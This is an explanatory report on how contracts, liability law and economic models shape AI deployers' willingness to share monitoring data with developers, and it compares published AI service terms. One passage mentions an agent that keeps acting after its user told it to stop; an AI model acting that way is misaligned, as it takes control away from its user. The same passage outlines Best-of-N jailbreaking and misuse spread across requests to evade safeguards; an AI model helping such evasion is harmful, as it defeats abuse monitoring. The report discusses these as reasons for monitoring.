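# How contracts and liability affect deployers' cooperation with AI developers' safety evaluations

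## Developers, deployers and the people outside the contract

Most companies that use an advanced AI model did not build it. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and supplies it to others. A deployer uses the model in its own work or builds it into a product. Developers test their models before release, but much of the information they need to judge a model's safety emerges later, inside deployers' businesses, where developers often cannot see it. The contracts between the companies and the law on who pays when a model causes damage both affect whether deployers choose to share that information. Some of the people harmed by a model's use or testing are third parties, meaning they have no contract with the developer or the deployer.

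### One request and who sees it

Suppose a bookkeeper at a building firm asks the assistant in her accounting program why the firm paid an invoice twice. The company that sells the program is the deployer. Its software combines her question with instructions, ledger entries and a list of tools the model may use, perhaps a ledger search and a function that drafts emails. The model receives the combined text, called the prompt, and returns an output, which may be an answer or an instruction to run one of the tools.

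Many deployers buy through a cloud intermediary, a company that hosts the developer's model and holds the contract with the deployer. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a deployer buying this way may have no contract with the developer. On Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon's cloud arm AWS, the developer delivers the model and AWS copies it into accounts that only AWS runs. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers cannot access those accounts, so they see no logs, prompts or outputs. Anthropic therefore doesn't see the question the bookkeeper sends to its model.

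Developers may still receive a little information. In April 2026, AWS wrote that it might share classifier metrics with them. These classifiers are programs that sort text by type of harm. AWS's later wording, in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, does not mention metrics and rules out sharing stored prompts and outputs.

The arrangements below come from OpenAI's documentation for its API (the connection through which a customer's software sends requests), AWS's *Data retention* and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Other routes, and other models on the same route, work differently. Claude is Anthropic's family of models. Under zero data retention, the developer promises not to keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing a request.

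| Route | Who stores prompts and outputs under the standard terms | What the developer can read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | Prompts, outputs and classifier results |
| OpenAI's API with zero data retention | Nobody, for abuse monitoring; some features still store data | No monitoring logs of content, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse |
| Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days | Neither prompts nor outputs |
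| Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon Bedrock | Nobody | Neither prompts nor outputs |
| Claude Fable 5 on Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, for 30 days | Content that approved reviewers open, for example after a flag |

Claude Fable 5 runs on Amazon's cloud under two arrangements, and Anthropic can review the traffic under only one of them. If a deployer says only that it "uses Claude on AWS", a reader cannot tell who holds the record of its traffic.

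The deployer also lacks some information. Schnurr notes that a company reaching a model through an API typically has no access to the logs on the model's side. The company knows its customers and how the parts of its product fit together, while the developer knows about updates and risks that have surfaced elsewhere. Neither can see everything that happened to the bookkeeper's request.

### Why testing goes on after release

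Developers argued through 2026 that some misuse can be detected only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds attackers who coordinate across accounts. It also describes a risk that involves no attacker, in which an agent (a model that carries out a long task with tools) may keep acting after its user has told it to stop. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the case of thieves who use an enterprise customer's credentials, so their requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

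Both companies had a policy to defend when they wrote this, and neither announcement gives a count of the misuse that stored data has caught. The argument for storing content is also stronger in some cases than in others. A developer might not need the text to notice a crude Best-of-N attack, since a running count of blocked requests per account could be enough. The text matters when each request looks innocent by itself and only the sequence reveals the purpose. In those cases it is hard to see a substitute for storing the content, though someone other than the developer could store it.

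Stored data helps only if someone can link the individual records. When Anthropic studied how people use its agents in February 2026, it could analyse traffic on its public API only one tool call at a time, so it could not reconstruct longer sequences of actions. In Claude Code, its own programming product, it could link requests across sessions. A developer therefore knows most about how people use its own products, where it doesn't need a deployer's help.

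A laboratory test also leaves out the deployer's part of the system, because the developer doesn't have the accounting program's ledger, email function or customers. Schnurr observes that the documents a system looks up while it works may change continuously, and that several agents working together may behave in ways that their separate models do not.

Even a test on perfectly realistic requests could miss rare failures. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches roughly 3/*n*. Suppose a model completes ten thousand trials without a failure. At 95% confidence, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. If it answered ten million requests a day, it could then fail about 3,000 times a day. The formula also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones,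 which the previous paragraph gives reason to doubt.

Monitoring after release provides trials that the laboratory could not run, and it makes sense to treat it as a continuation of the same evaluation with a larger and more realistic sample. EU law already takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Their suppliers must collect and analyse performance data over a system's lifetime, and some of that data may come from deployers.

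### What cooperation consists of

Developers want three kinds of help from deployers, and a deployer may well give one and refuse the others.

- Sharing monitoring data: the prompts, outputs, logs, safety alerts and incident reports that a model's use produces. This comes in degrees. A deployer can hand over the full text, or it can let automated systems read the text and pass on only the category and severity of an alert, which is what OpenAI proposed to receive under a scheme that it previewed in August 2026. A written incident report may be worth more than either, because a log of prompts does not record that a customer lost money. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, argued that deployers need a way to send problems back up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix them.
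- Accepting staged access: release to a few approved users first, with wider access or fewer restrictions later. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed the company's Mythos models as open to approved partners only and its Fable models as generally available. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, and Fable 5 has additional safeguards. A deployer outside the approved group has to build on the more restricted version, perhaps while a competitor inside it does not.
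- Taking part in pre-deployment evaluation: testing a model's capabilities and safeguards before general release. FIS, a company that runs payment and banking infrastructure, told Anthropic that it already tests the developer's most advanced models against its own systems through Project Glasswing, a limited-access programme. Finding a hole in those systems before an attacker does is worth something to FIS whatever Anthropic learns from the exercise, so this kind of help may partly pay for itself.

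### The levers

The bluntest way to secure deployers' cooperation is to make access to a model depend on it. Bedrock customers choose how much data retention they permit, from none to retention with human review by AWS. If the setting falls below what a model requires, Bedrock rejects the request with an error, according to AWS's documentation. Under the 30-day retention rule that Anthropic introduced in June 2026 for its most capable models, a deployer without an exemption must permit storage and possible review before it can send any prompts to Claude Fable 5.

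Suspension applies the same principle after a suspected violation. AWS may ask the customer about the violation and may cut off a customer that does not answer. This power belongs to AWS as the intermediary. A developer whose model runs on Bedrock has no record of what happened and, in many cases, no contract with the deployer that it could enforce.

Offering customers a financial incentive to share data is a gentler approach. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes free daily usage for some customers on traffic that they share. Customers in the higher usage tiers get up to 1 million tokens (fragments of words, the unit of billing) a day on its larger models and 10 million on its smaller ones. Customers who share evaluation data get up to seven free evaluation runs a week. OpenAI uses the shared data for training as well as evaluation,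 and it excludes accounts with zero data retention. The offer therefore attracts the customers who mind sharing least, and it is poor evidence of what would persuade more cautious customers, such as banks.

Two contract terms shift the cost of harm between the parties. An indemnity commits one party to covering the other's losses from specified claims, and a liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. A developer could make either depend on the deployer's conduct, for instance by covering only deployers that leave its safeguards switched on. Contracts can also attach duties to privacy, as when customers to whom OpenAI grants zero data retention become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies.

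Developers and deployers have little control over liability law and insurance. A court can order a deployer to compensate someone outside the contract, regardless of the terms the deployer agreed with the developer. An insurer that expects to pay such awards can require logs or safety tests as a condition of coverage, or charge more without them.

### Why a deployer might refuse

Confidentiality is the objection developers report most prominently. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on a design that keeps monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage. Many of them work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and they wanted their own staff to do any review. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the retention rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict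 internal use of the models. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a supplier hold personal data for a lawful purpose under a suitable agreement, so Willing's statement that storing proprietary data violates the regulation is too strong as a general claim. Anthropic itself said that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found retention "difficult".

Deployers also owe duties to their own clients. The accounting-software company will have told the building firm where its ledger goes. If another company starts to hold that data, the software company may have to notify every customer and amend its contracts, a burden that enterprises described to Anthropic. Anthropic does not charge for its customer-storage scheme, but the deployer still has to pay the cloud provider for storing, reading, writing and moving the data, and have an employee review the alerts.

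Records also create legal exposure. A court can order a company to produce its logs, and a log may show that the deployer had warning of a problem and did nothing. Automatic deletion only partly reduces this exposure, since Anthropic keeps data past the usual period during a safety investigation or where the law requires it. Logs can also clear a deployer, but a company deciding whether to keep them does not know whether they will help or hurt its case.

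A deployer may also distrust its supplier because the two compete. Cognition and Factory sell AI programming agents built on Claude, while Anthropic sells Claude Code. Records of what those companies' customers ask for and where the product fails would be useful to a rival. Anthropic states that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. A deployer can get such a promise written into a contract more easily than it can check whether the supplier is keeping it.

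Most of the public evidence on these objections comes from developers, who reported their customers' complaints while announcing products that addressed them. Such announcements are a natural place to mention worries about storage and encryption keys, but not fear of litigation or of the supplier itself, so those fears may be more common than the announcements suggest.

### Contract and tort

A contract creates duties between the parties that sign it. If a deployer breaks a promise to share its logs, the developer can sue for its losses or end the service. An outsider harmed because the deployer withheld the logs normally cannot sue on that promise, although some legal systems let outsiders enforce a term that the parties wrote for their benefit.

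Tort law deals with wrongs between people whether or not they have a contract. In negligence, the tort most likely to matter here, a victim must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, failed in it, and thereby caused the harm. In many countries, a victim suing under product liability must prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but need not prove that anyone was careless. Legal systems differ on whether an AI model counts as a product.

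Courts did not always let people sue a manufacturer with which they had no contract. The American turning point was *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). MacPherson had bought his car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick, and he was hurt when a wheel that Buick had bought from another firm collapsed. New York's highest court held Buick liable anyway, because the company could foresee that a car with a bad wheel would hurt whoever drove it, and a reasonable inspection would have found the fault.

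The difference matters most when the liable company can't pay in full. Suppose a thief steals the accounting-software company's access key and uses the model to break into a hospital, which loses $20 million. A court finds the software company negligent and liable for all of it. The company's contract caps the developer's liability to it at $1 million. The cap does not bind the hospital, which can claim the full $20 million from the software company and can also sue the developer if it can prove fault there. But if the software company then seeks a share from the developer under the contract, it can recover no more than $1 million. If the software company has only $2 million, the hospital can collect only $2 million from it. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too few assets or too little insurance to pay the damages it owes. An indemnity from the developer might give the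 software company more money to pay the hospital, but the hospital has no say in whether the two companies agree on one.

The hospital also has to find out whom to sue. The evidence linking the attack to the stolen key, and showing whether anyone ignored a warning, may exist only in logs that the deployer was not required to keep. Liability can therefore encourage a deployer to monitor, because stopping the attack avoids the claim, but it can also discourage monitoring, because without a record nobody may ever trace the attack.

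## What economic models predict about sharing safety data

Liability can encourage a deployer to share its records or discourage it from doing so, depending on who would have to pay after an accident, how much money they have, and what the records would prove. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1960s, usually involving ranchers, power companies or gun owners, and since 2023 a few papers have applied similar reasoning to AI. Nearly all of this work starts from assumptions about what a company wants and knows, then deduces what it would do. None of the models measures how real deployers or developers behave, so they can show that an incentive exists but not how strong it is in practice.

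### The bargain between deployer and developer

Suppose that sharing monitoring data lowers the yearly chance of an accident from *p*₀ to *p*₁. An accident does damage *H* to outsiders, and the deployer and developer together would have to pay *L* of it. Sharing costs *c*, which includes storage, staff time and whatever the deployer loses in confidentiality. The two companies gain from sharing if

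(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c*

while society, counting the companies and the outsiders together, gains if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *c*.

The two conditions differ only by *H* − *L*, the harm that neither company pays for. If the companies pay for all of the harm, they share data exactly when sharing is worth its cost. Otherwise, they will sometimes refuse to share data that would be worth sharing.

The first condition includes only the companies' total liability, because whichever company would save money can pay the other. Ronald Coase made this argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), using the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he keeps only the cattle that earn him more than the damage they cause. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer pays him to keep fewer, and the herd ends up the same size. This result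 requires that bargaining costs nothing and that everyone affected can take part. Coase thought costless bargaining was very unrealistic, and much of his article is about what happens without it.

In an illustrative example, an accident would do $50 million of harm to outsiders. Sharing safety data cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1% and costs the deployer $200,000 a year. Expected harm falls from $1 million to $500,000 a year, for a net gain to society of $300,000 a year. Whether the companies share the data depends on the liability rule.

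| Who pays after an accident | Deployer expects to pay (without → with sharing) | Developer expects to pay (without → with sharing) | Joint saving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer alone, which has $10 million | $200,000 → $100,000 | Nothing | $100,000 | No sharing |
| The deployer pays $10 million and the developer $30 million | $200,000 → $100,000 | $600,000 → $300,000 | $400,000 | Sharing, for a discount between $100,000 and $300,000 |
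| The same, but shared records raise the chance of proving fault from 50% to 100% | $100,000 → $100,000 | $300,000 → $300,000 | Nothing | No sharing |

If only the deployer is liable, it would spend $200,000 to save $100,000, so it refuses to share its safety data. The developer owes nothing, so it has no reason to cover the difference.

If the developer must also pay $30 million of the shortfall, the data saves it $300,000 a year. The deployer still loses $100,000 a year by sharing, so any annual discount between $100,000 and $300,000 leaves both companies better off. Sharing would also pay with a smaller developer share, as long as the two companies together owe more than $20 million per accident, because 1% of $20 million is the $200,000 that sharing costs.

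The companies again gain nothing from the bargain if the records also help victims win. Sharing cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1% but raises the chance that the victim can prove fault from 50% to 100%. The companies face a 1% chance of paying $40 million either way, so they would spend $200,000 on sharing without reducing that risk. The whole benefit of fewer accidents would go to outsiders, whose uncompensated losses would fall from $600,000 a year to $100,000.

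Outsiders would pay the deployer to share if they could. Even where the deployer alone is liable, outsiders lose an expected $800,000 a year without sharing and $400,000 with it, so they could cover the deployer's $100,000 shortfall and still gain. But Coase's argument, which works for the two companies, fails for outsiders because the ones who would benefit are whichever hospitals or firms the next accident hits. They don't know in advance who they are, so they can't negotiate with a software company beforehand.

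The calculations also include only liability as a motive. A deployer has a further reason to share if an accident would drive away its customers or damage its own systems. A deployer that worries about competition from its supplier has a larger *c*.

### Deployers that cannot pay

A deployer with $10 million loses the same $10 million whether an accident costs outsiders $10 million or $50 million. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what follows from this. In his model a company chooses how much care to take, *x*, measured by its cost, and more care lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident. Society wants the level of care that minimises

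*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*.

A company with assets *y*, smaller than *H*, that must pay for any accident it causes will minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

instead, at least if it cares only about average outcomes. It therefore takes too little care, and if its assets are small enough it takes none. It also takes on activities that it should have left alone. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

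That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for the accidents it causes however careful it was. In Shavell's model the problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. Suppose courts treated data sharing as part of reasonable care. A deployer with $10 million would then save its whole expected liability of $200,000 by sharing, which just covers the cost. Any richer deployer would share unprompted, while under strict liability a deployer would need more than $20 million to do so. But a court would first have to decide that reasonable care includes sending logs to a supplier, which is far from obvious.

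A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, disputed how general this ranking is. Shavell assumed that care takes effort, not money. If care costs money, the paper finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence. One reason is that a company heading for insolvency would have lost the money to its victims anyway, so spending it on precautions is partly free. Only part of the burden of sharing data is monetary, since the deployer pays for storage but a client's unease doesn't cost it money, at least at first. With the illustrative figures, treating the precaution as a monetary cost lowers the strict-liability threshold from $20 million to $19.8 million and leaves the negligence threshold at $10 million. The change is small because the precaution costs so little compared with the deployer's assets.

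A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy liability insurance, although insurance is the obvious remedy. Full cover for the deployer, priced at the average payout, would cost $1 million a year, while without insurance it expects to pay $200,000. The other $800,000 would cover harm that it would otherwise have left to the victims. Shavell shows that even a company that dislikes risk will buy no insurance if its assets fall below some critical level. Above that level, the company buys full cover and takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe its precautions and price them. Otherwise, it buys partial cover and usually takes too little care.

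In his examples, an insurer can cheaply verify that a company has installed a safety device, but may not be able to tell how well a utility trains its reactor operators. Data sharing seems more like the safety device, because an insurer could confirm that a deployer's logging is on and that the records reach the intended recipient. It would find it much harder to tell whether anyone at the deployer reads the alerts carefully.

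A government can also require deployers to insure or to hold a minimum amount of capital. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe them and to weaken precautions when they cannot. The example shows both effects. If the insurer checks whether the deployer shares, sharing lowers the premium from $1 million to $500,000, which saves more than the $200,000 that sharing costs. If the insurer doesn't check, the premium is the same either way, so a fully covered deployer saves nothing by sharing and has less reason to share than it would without insurance.

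A capital requirement above $20 million would also lead deployers to share data without any help from the developer. But Shavell points out that it may shut out companies that have few assets but whose activities are worthwhile. A start-up that sells a scheduling assistant to dentists would need the capital even though it might never come close to causing a $50 million accident.

### Making the developer pay the rest

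Residual liability avoids some of these difficulties where the developer has more money than the deployer. Hay and Spier (2005) make the argument for it in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, with products such as guns and lawnmowers in mind. In their model, a manufacturer decides how much to spend on safety features. The buyer sees those features before buying, then decides how carefully to use the product. Competition keeps the price equal to the manufacturer's costs, including any damages it expects to pay.

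If buyers can pay for all the harm they do, the law should not hold manufacturers liable. These buyers will be careful, will pay extra for features that prevent harm, and will not buy the product if its risk outweighs its benefit. Buyers who cannot pay for the harm are careless, prefer cheaper and more dangerous versions, and buy too many of them.

Under residual liability, the manufacturer pays any damages that the buyer can't. It therefore adds every safety feature that is worth its cost, and the higher price deters purchases that do more harm than good. Residual liability doesn't make buyers more careful, because they still can't lose more than they own. Hay and Spier show that no other strict-liability rule does better, as long as buyers are equally wealthy and equally dangerous.

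Under residual liability, the deployer in the example would still refuse to share its logs for free, but the developer now has a reason to pay for them. Hay and Spier assume that manufacturers cannot observe or control what buyers do after the sale, so manufacturers in their model do not have this option. An AI developer can often see whether the logs arrive and can require them in its contract. In this respect, the model may understate what residual liability could achieve in AI, at least where the deployer buys directly from the developer.

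The rule can also backfire badly. Hay and Spier give the example of a product that costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine per cent of buyers cause no harm and value it at $12.99. The other 1% each cause $300 of harm, value it at $310.01 and have no money to pay damages. If manufacturers aren't liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. Society gains $2.99 from each harmless buyer and one cent from each harmful one.

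If the manufacturer is liable, it must raise the price to $13 to cover 1% of $300. That is one cent more than harmless buyers will pay, so they stop buying. Only harmful buyers remain, so the price rises to $310, and all of them still buy. Liability therefore prevents no harm and destroys nearly all the product's value.

The problem arises when the people who do the most harm are the least sensitive to price. A fraudster who makes a fortune from an AI model, for example, might still pay a surcharge that drives away a charity. Hay and Spier assume that the manufacturer cannot tell the two kinds of buyer apart, so it cannot charge them different prices. Monitoring data could therefore be valuable to deployers themselves. In Hay and Spier's example, a harmless buyer would pay any amount under $2.99 to prove that it is harmless and get the $10 price back. Residual liability might then lead harmless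 deployers to volunteer their records, which would make anyone who refused look risky. But a deployer that refused for reasons unrelated to risk, such as a law firm protecting its clients' secrets, would end up paying the same price as a fraudster.

Hay and Spier find another distortion when buyers differ in wealth and manufacturers cannot tell which ones are rich. If everyone bought the same version, a solvent buyer would pay for accidents twice, once through the higher price and once in court. Manufacturers therefore compete for solvent buyers with a version that costs more and is safer than it needs to be, because a cheaper, less safe version would attract insolvent buyers too. If enough buyers are solvent, society does better with no manufacturer liability. This is probably a smaller problem for AI deployers than for gun owners, because a developer can ask a company for its accounts or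 for proof of insurance.

A tax on the product could also produce the right price, but Hay and Spier note that a tax alone gives manufacturers too little reason to improve the design. A tax on model use would likewise give a developer no reason to ask anyone for logs.

A developer facing residual liability might try to shed it by contract, for example with an indemnity that obliges the deployer to reimburse it. If both companies are solvent, the clause mostly changes the price, because the deployer will want a discount for taking on the risk. The clause is worth nothing if the deployer's $10 million has already gone to the victims, and the developer still pays. A developer could undermine the rule more seriously by keeping its assets out of reach, for instance by running the risky business through a thinly funded subsidiary.

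It is also unclear how many companies the rule should cover. Hay and Spier model a single manufacturer, but they raise the Oklahoma City bombing, in which the bomber combined fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck. Similarly, an AI model may reach its user through a cloud intermediary and use tools that other companies supply. Making each of these companies pay brings *L* closer to *H*, but it also adds a party to the negotiation over data, and the bargain depends on low bargaining costs.

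### When the records become evidence

Hay and Spier assume that victims receive compensation automatically, but a real victim has to find the responsible company and prove the case. Economists long treated a company that escapes a lawsuit and a company that can't pay as the same problem. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue for treating them separately. The distinction affects the remedy. If a wealthy company escapes half the time, a court can restore its incentives by doubling the award when it is caught, but doubling the award has no effect on a company with no money.

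Sharing records lowers the companies' expected payments only if it reduces accidents by a larger factor than it raises the chance of proving fault. In the example both factors are two, so expected payments stay the same. If victims could already prove fault 75% of the time without shared records, sharing would save the companies a combined $200,000, just enough to cover its cost. If victims could prove fault less than 50% of the time without them, sharing would increase the damages the companies expect to pay, even though it would reduce accidents.

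This analysis assumes that the companies were at fault in every accident, but records can also show that they were not. Suppose they were at fault in only four accidents out of ten, and that without records courts still found against them half the time. If shared records let courts get every case right, expected payments would fall from $400,000 to $160,000 and sharing would pay for itself. A careful deployer may therefore want to share records even if a careless one would not. But it has to be confident of its own conduct before it has seen the logs, and investigating that conduct costs money.

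*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyzes a company's incentive to investigate its own risks. The main result is that strict liability makes this incentive the right size, because a company that will pay for all the harm it does values a warning as much as society does.

That result depends on the company being able to pay. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a deployer's product has a flaw, the flaw creates a 4% yearly chance of a $50 million accident, and a repair costs $500,000. For a company that can pay in full, the flaw costs an expected $2 million a year, so it would repair a flaw it knew about. Without a test it would not repair, because the expected loss is only $200,000. A test lets it spend the $500,000 only when the flaw exists, or $50,000 on average, so the test is worth up to $150,000. A deployer with only $10 million can lose no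 more than that, so the flaw costs it an expected $400,000. This is less than the cost of the repair, so it wouldn't repair even a known flaw, and the test is worth nothing to it. A judgment-proof deployer, which can't pay in full for the harm it causes, may therefore have no use for what its logs would reveal, even if it doesn't fear the information.

Deployers have more reason to fear creating evidence under negligence, because an unanswered warning in their logs may prove fault. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to show what the deployer knew, so the logs are less damaging. But the victim still has to show which product caused the harm, and when an AI model has been misused, the logs may be the only proof of that. Moving from negligence to strict liability therefore removes only part of the disincentive to create evidence.

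A court could also count missing records against the company that failed to keep or share them. If it presumed fault in those cases, victims would win whether or not the companies shared, and the joint saving in the example would rise back to $400,000. This would hurt deployers that had good reasons for not keeping data, such as a promise to clients to delete it.

Governments could instead require the records directly. Shavell finds in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that liability falls short because victims may not sue and companies may not be able to pay, while regulation falls short because the regulator doesn't know enough about each risk. Using both generally works better than using either alone. A regulator might know that deployers should keep incident records without knowing which prompts they should review, and liability could give the companies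 a reason to work that out.

### Rewarding what a developer can count

The discount in the example assumes that the developer gets what it pays for. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, examines this assumption for employees who divide their effort between several tasks. If the employer can measure only one of the tasks, a strong reward for it draws effort away from the others. Teachers paid by test results, for example, may neglect everything the test leaves out. When the neglected tasks matter enough, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, provided the employee will do a reasonable amount of each task without one.

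A developer can count the logs it receives, but it cannot easily judge whether a deployer investigated a strange output, asked a customer what had happened, or wrote an incident report that would help others. A discount per million tokens of shared logs would reward volume, so the deployer might send its most routine traffic and withhold the problematic cases. Paying for a low number of reported incidents would be worse, since the easiest way to earn that reward is to report less.

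Holmström and Milgrom's argument is weaker for forms of sharing that take little staff time. Once an engineer has set up automatic log forwarding, the deployer's staff have as much time to investigate incidents as before, so a reward for forwarding needn't reduce that work. The argument is stronger for incident reports and joint testing, which depend on skilled attention, because the developer sees only the finished document.

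### Models of AI supply chains

Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari applied bargaining theory to the AI supply chain in *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023). In the game, a generalist company builds a general-purpose model to some level of performance, and a specialist then adapts it to a particular field. Both investments cost money, so the companies agree beforehand how to split the revenue. For a broad class of costs and revenues, some splits lead both to invest, even when one faces much higher costs than the other. With several specialists, each will contribute, free-ride on the others' investment or stay out.

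This is encouraging for data that improves the product, because a revenue share can pay for it without help from liability law. But the model leaves out third parties. An accident that hurts a stranger and costs neither company revenue would not affect the split, so the bargain is a poor guide to safety that customers don't pay for. The model also assumes that the companies can agree on and enforce a division of revenue, which is hard for a small deployer clicking through a developer's standard terms.

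The same three researchers added safety and a regulator in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both. A weak minimum imposed only on the specialist can make the finished product less safe than it would be with no minimum. Roughly, the generalist can spend less on safety because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. Stronger standards that bind both companies can leave both better off, since each can count on the other to do its part.

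The finding suggests that making deployers alone responsible for monitoring might lead developers to invest less in their own monitoring. This inference goes beyond the paper, which assumes that the regulator can measure and enforce safety. Developers want monitoring data largely because nobody can measure a model's safety that well in advance.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) proposes, without a formal model, a "liability matrix" that assigns liability according to how often a system changes and where the problem comes from. For example, if a car park uses a camera to read licence plates and the country changes its plate design, the developer should be liable for failing to update the system. If someone drives in with a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss, because guarding against such tricks is its job. If people try to manipulate a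 chat system that developers keep updating with users' data, the developer and deployer should be jointly liable, because both can do something about it.

Kretschmer and colleagues' reason for joint liability is close to the bargaining argument. The deployer deals with the user but may lack the knowledge or power to fix the model, and a good fix may depend on how the deployer uses it. Making both companies liable gives them a reason to work together. Kretschmer and colleagues also want a joint duty to correct unlawful outputs quickly, which the developer could not pass down to deployers by contract. Under their proposal, a developer could escape liability only if it had disclosed enough about its inputs, so withholding information would increase its risk of liability, as it would under a presumption of fault.

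Under joint liability, if each company expects to pay half the damages and cannot see what the other is doing, each may take too few precautions and hope that the other takes more. A contract can solve this only if the companies can observe each other's precautions, which requires some of the data that the rule was supposed to encourage them to share. The matrix doesn't address this weakness, but Kretschmer and colleagues do warn that too much liability for developers would favour large companies and discourage work on unfamiliar uses.

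In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) model a system in which people who benefit from an AI agent contribute credits towards letting it run, and people it harms contribute credits towards stopping it. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so the number of contributors matters more than their wealth. Five supporters who give 4 credits each count for 100, while one objector who gives 36 counts for 36. If support exceeds opposition by a set margin, the agent receives computing power for the next period, up to a safety limit that the vote cannot raise.

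Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a commercial deployer may not want to give outsiders a switch that stops its product. They expect a regulator to require the scheme in some cases and to make it more acceptable with a safe harbour that caps the liability of deployers that stay within the authorised limits. A similar cap could make companies willing to share records that prove fault. Suppose, again for illustration, that companies that share data owe at most $15 million between them per accident. Sharing would cut their expected payments from $400,000 to $150,000, which would save them more than sharing costs. Outsiders as a group would gain too, because their expected uncompensated losses would fall from $600,000 to $350,000. But a hospital that still suffered an accident would receive a certain $15 million instead of an even chance of $40 million, without having had any say in the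 arrangement.

Giving outsiders a vote works only if someone can identify them beforehand. Chandra and colleagues limit their model to agents whose effects are reversible and fall on a definable community, and exclude catastrophic harm. A town that uses an agent to schedule its buses could hold such a vote, but a hospital that a thief attacks with a stolen access key would not have been on the list of voters.

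## What published AI contracts require and offer

A small software company that wants a model in its product rarely gets to negotiate what safety data is worth, as deployers do in the bargaining models. It accepts standard terms that the developer wrote and can change later, in Anthropic's case with 30 days' notice. These terms give developers broad powers to monitor traffic and cut customers off. They require deployers to report very little about what goes wrong, and most of the financial protection they offer concerns copyright and other intellectual property.

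### OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms side by side

The comparison below draws on Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and *Service Specific Terms*, and on OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and *Usage policies* (2026, effective 20 November). Entries marked "2025" come from a services agreement that OpenAI issued in May 2025 and replaced in January 2026. According to machine-written summaries from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' online terms, the newer agreement keeps the liability cap, the indemnity for intellectual property claims and the power to suspend customers for violations.

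| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard storage of API prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days, longer for legal or safety reasons | Up to 30 days, longer for legal reasons or to enforce its usage policy |
| Reduced storage | Needs OpenAI's approval | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Why the developer may examine content | To enforce its policies and prevent abuse (2025) | To enforce its usage policy |
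| Incidents the customer must report | Unauthorised access to its account or the service (2025) | A compromised account or an attack on it |
| End users | Customer answers for them; OpenAI can ask it to suspend one (2025) | Customer answers for all activity under its account |
| Cooperation and audit | Customer can request OpenAI's security audit reports once a year (2025) | Customer must answer reasonable questions about its use |
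| Testing | No unsolicited safety testing or circumvention of safeguards; benchmarking allowed | No reverse engineering |
| Grounds for suspension | Violations, legal requirements, security emergencies (2025) | Suspected violations, threats to the service, legal bars, much higher costs |
| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Those over its content, its applications or use that breaks the agreement (2025) | Those over its inputs or use that breaks the rules |
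| Liability cap | 12 months' fees, with indemnities outside the cap | 12 months' fees, with indemnities outside the cap |
| Beta services | No indemnity | No indemnity; liability of at most $1,000 |

Deployers that buy through a cloud intermediary have to follow the intermediary's terms as well as the developer's. Anthropic also addresses its supplementary terms to customers on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and accepts no responsibility for either platform. A deployer on Bedrock may therefore have to answer Anthropic's questions about how it uses Claude. But Anthropic normally has no access to that deployer's prompts and outputs, so it would often not know there was anything to ask about.

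OpenAI requires companies to get its approval before they give others direct access to its models, which gives it a chance to insist on monitoring before those companies sign up any customers. A company that sells an accounting program with a built-in assistant doesn't need this approval.

### Sharing by default

By default, the developer may store a deployer's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. A deployer that wants to avoid this has to apply for an exemption, which the developer may refuse. The default probably gives the developer data from many deployers that have no strong view about storage, without any discount or threat of liability.

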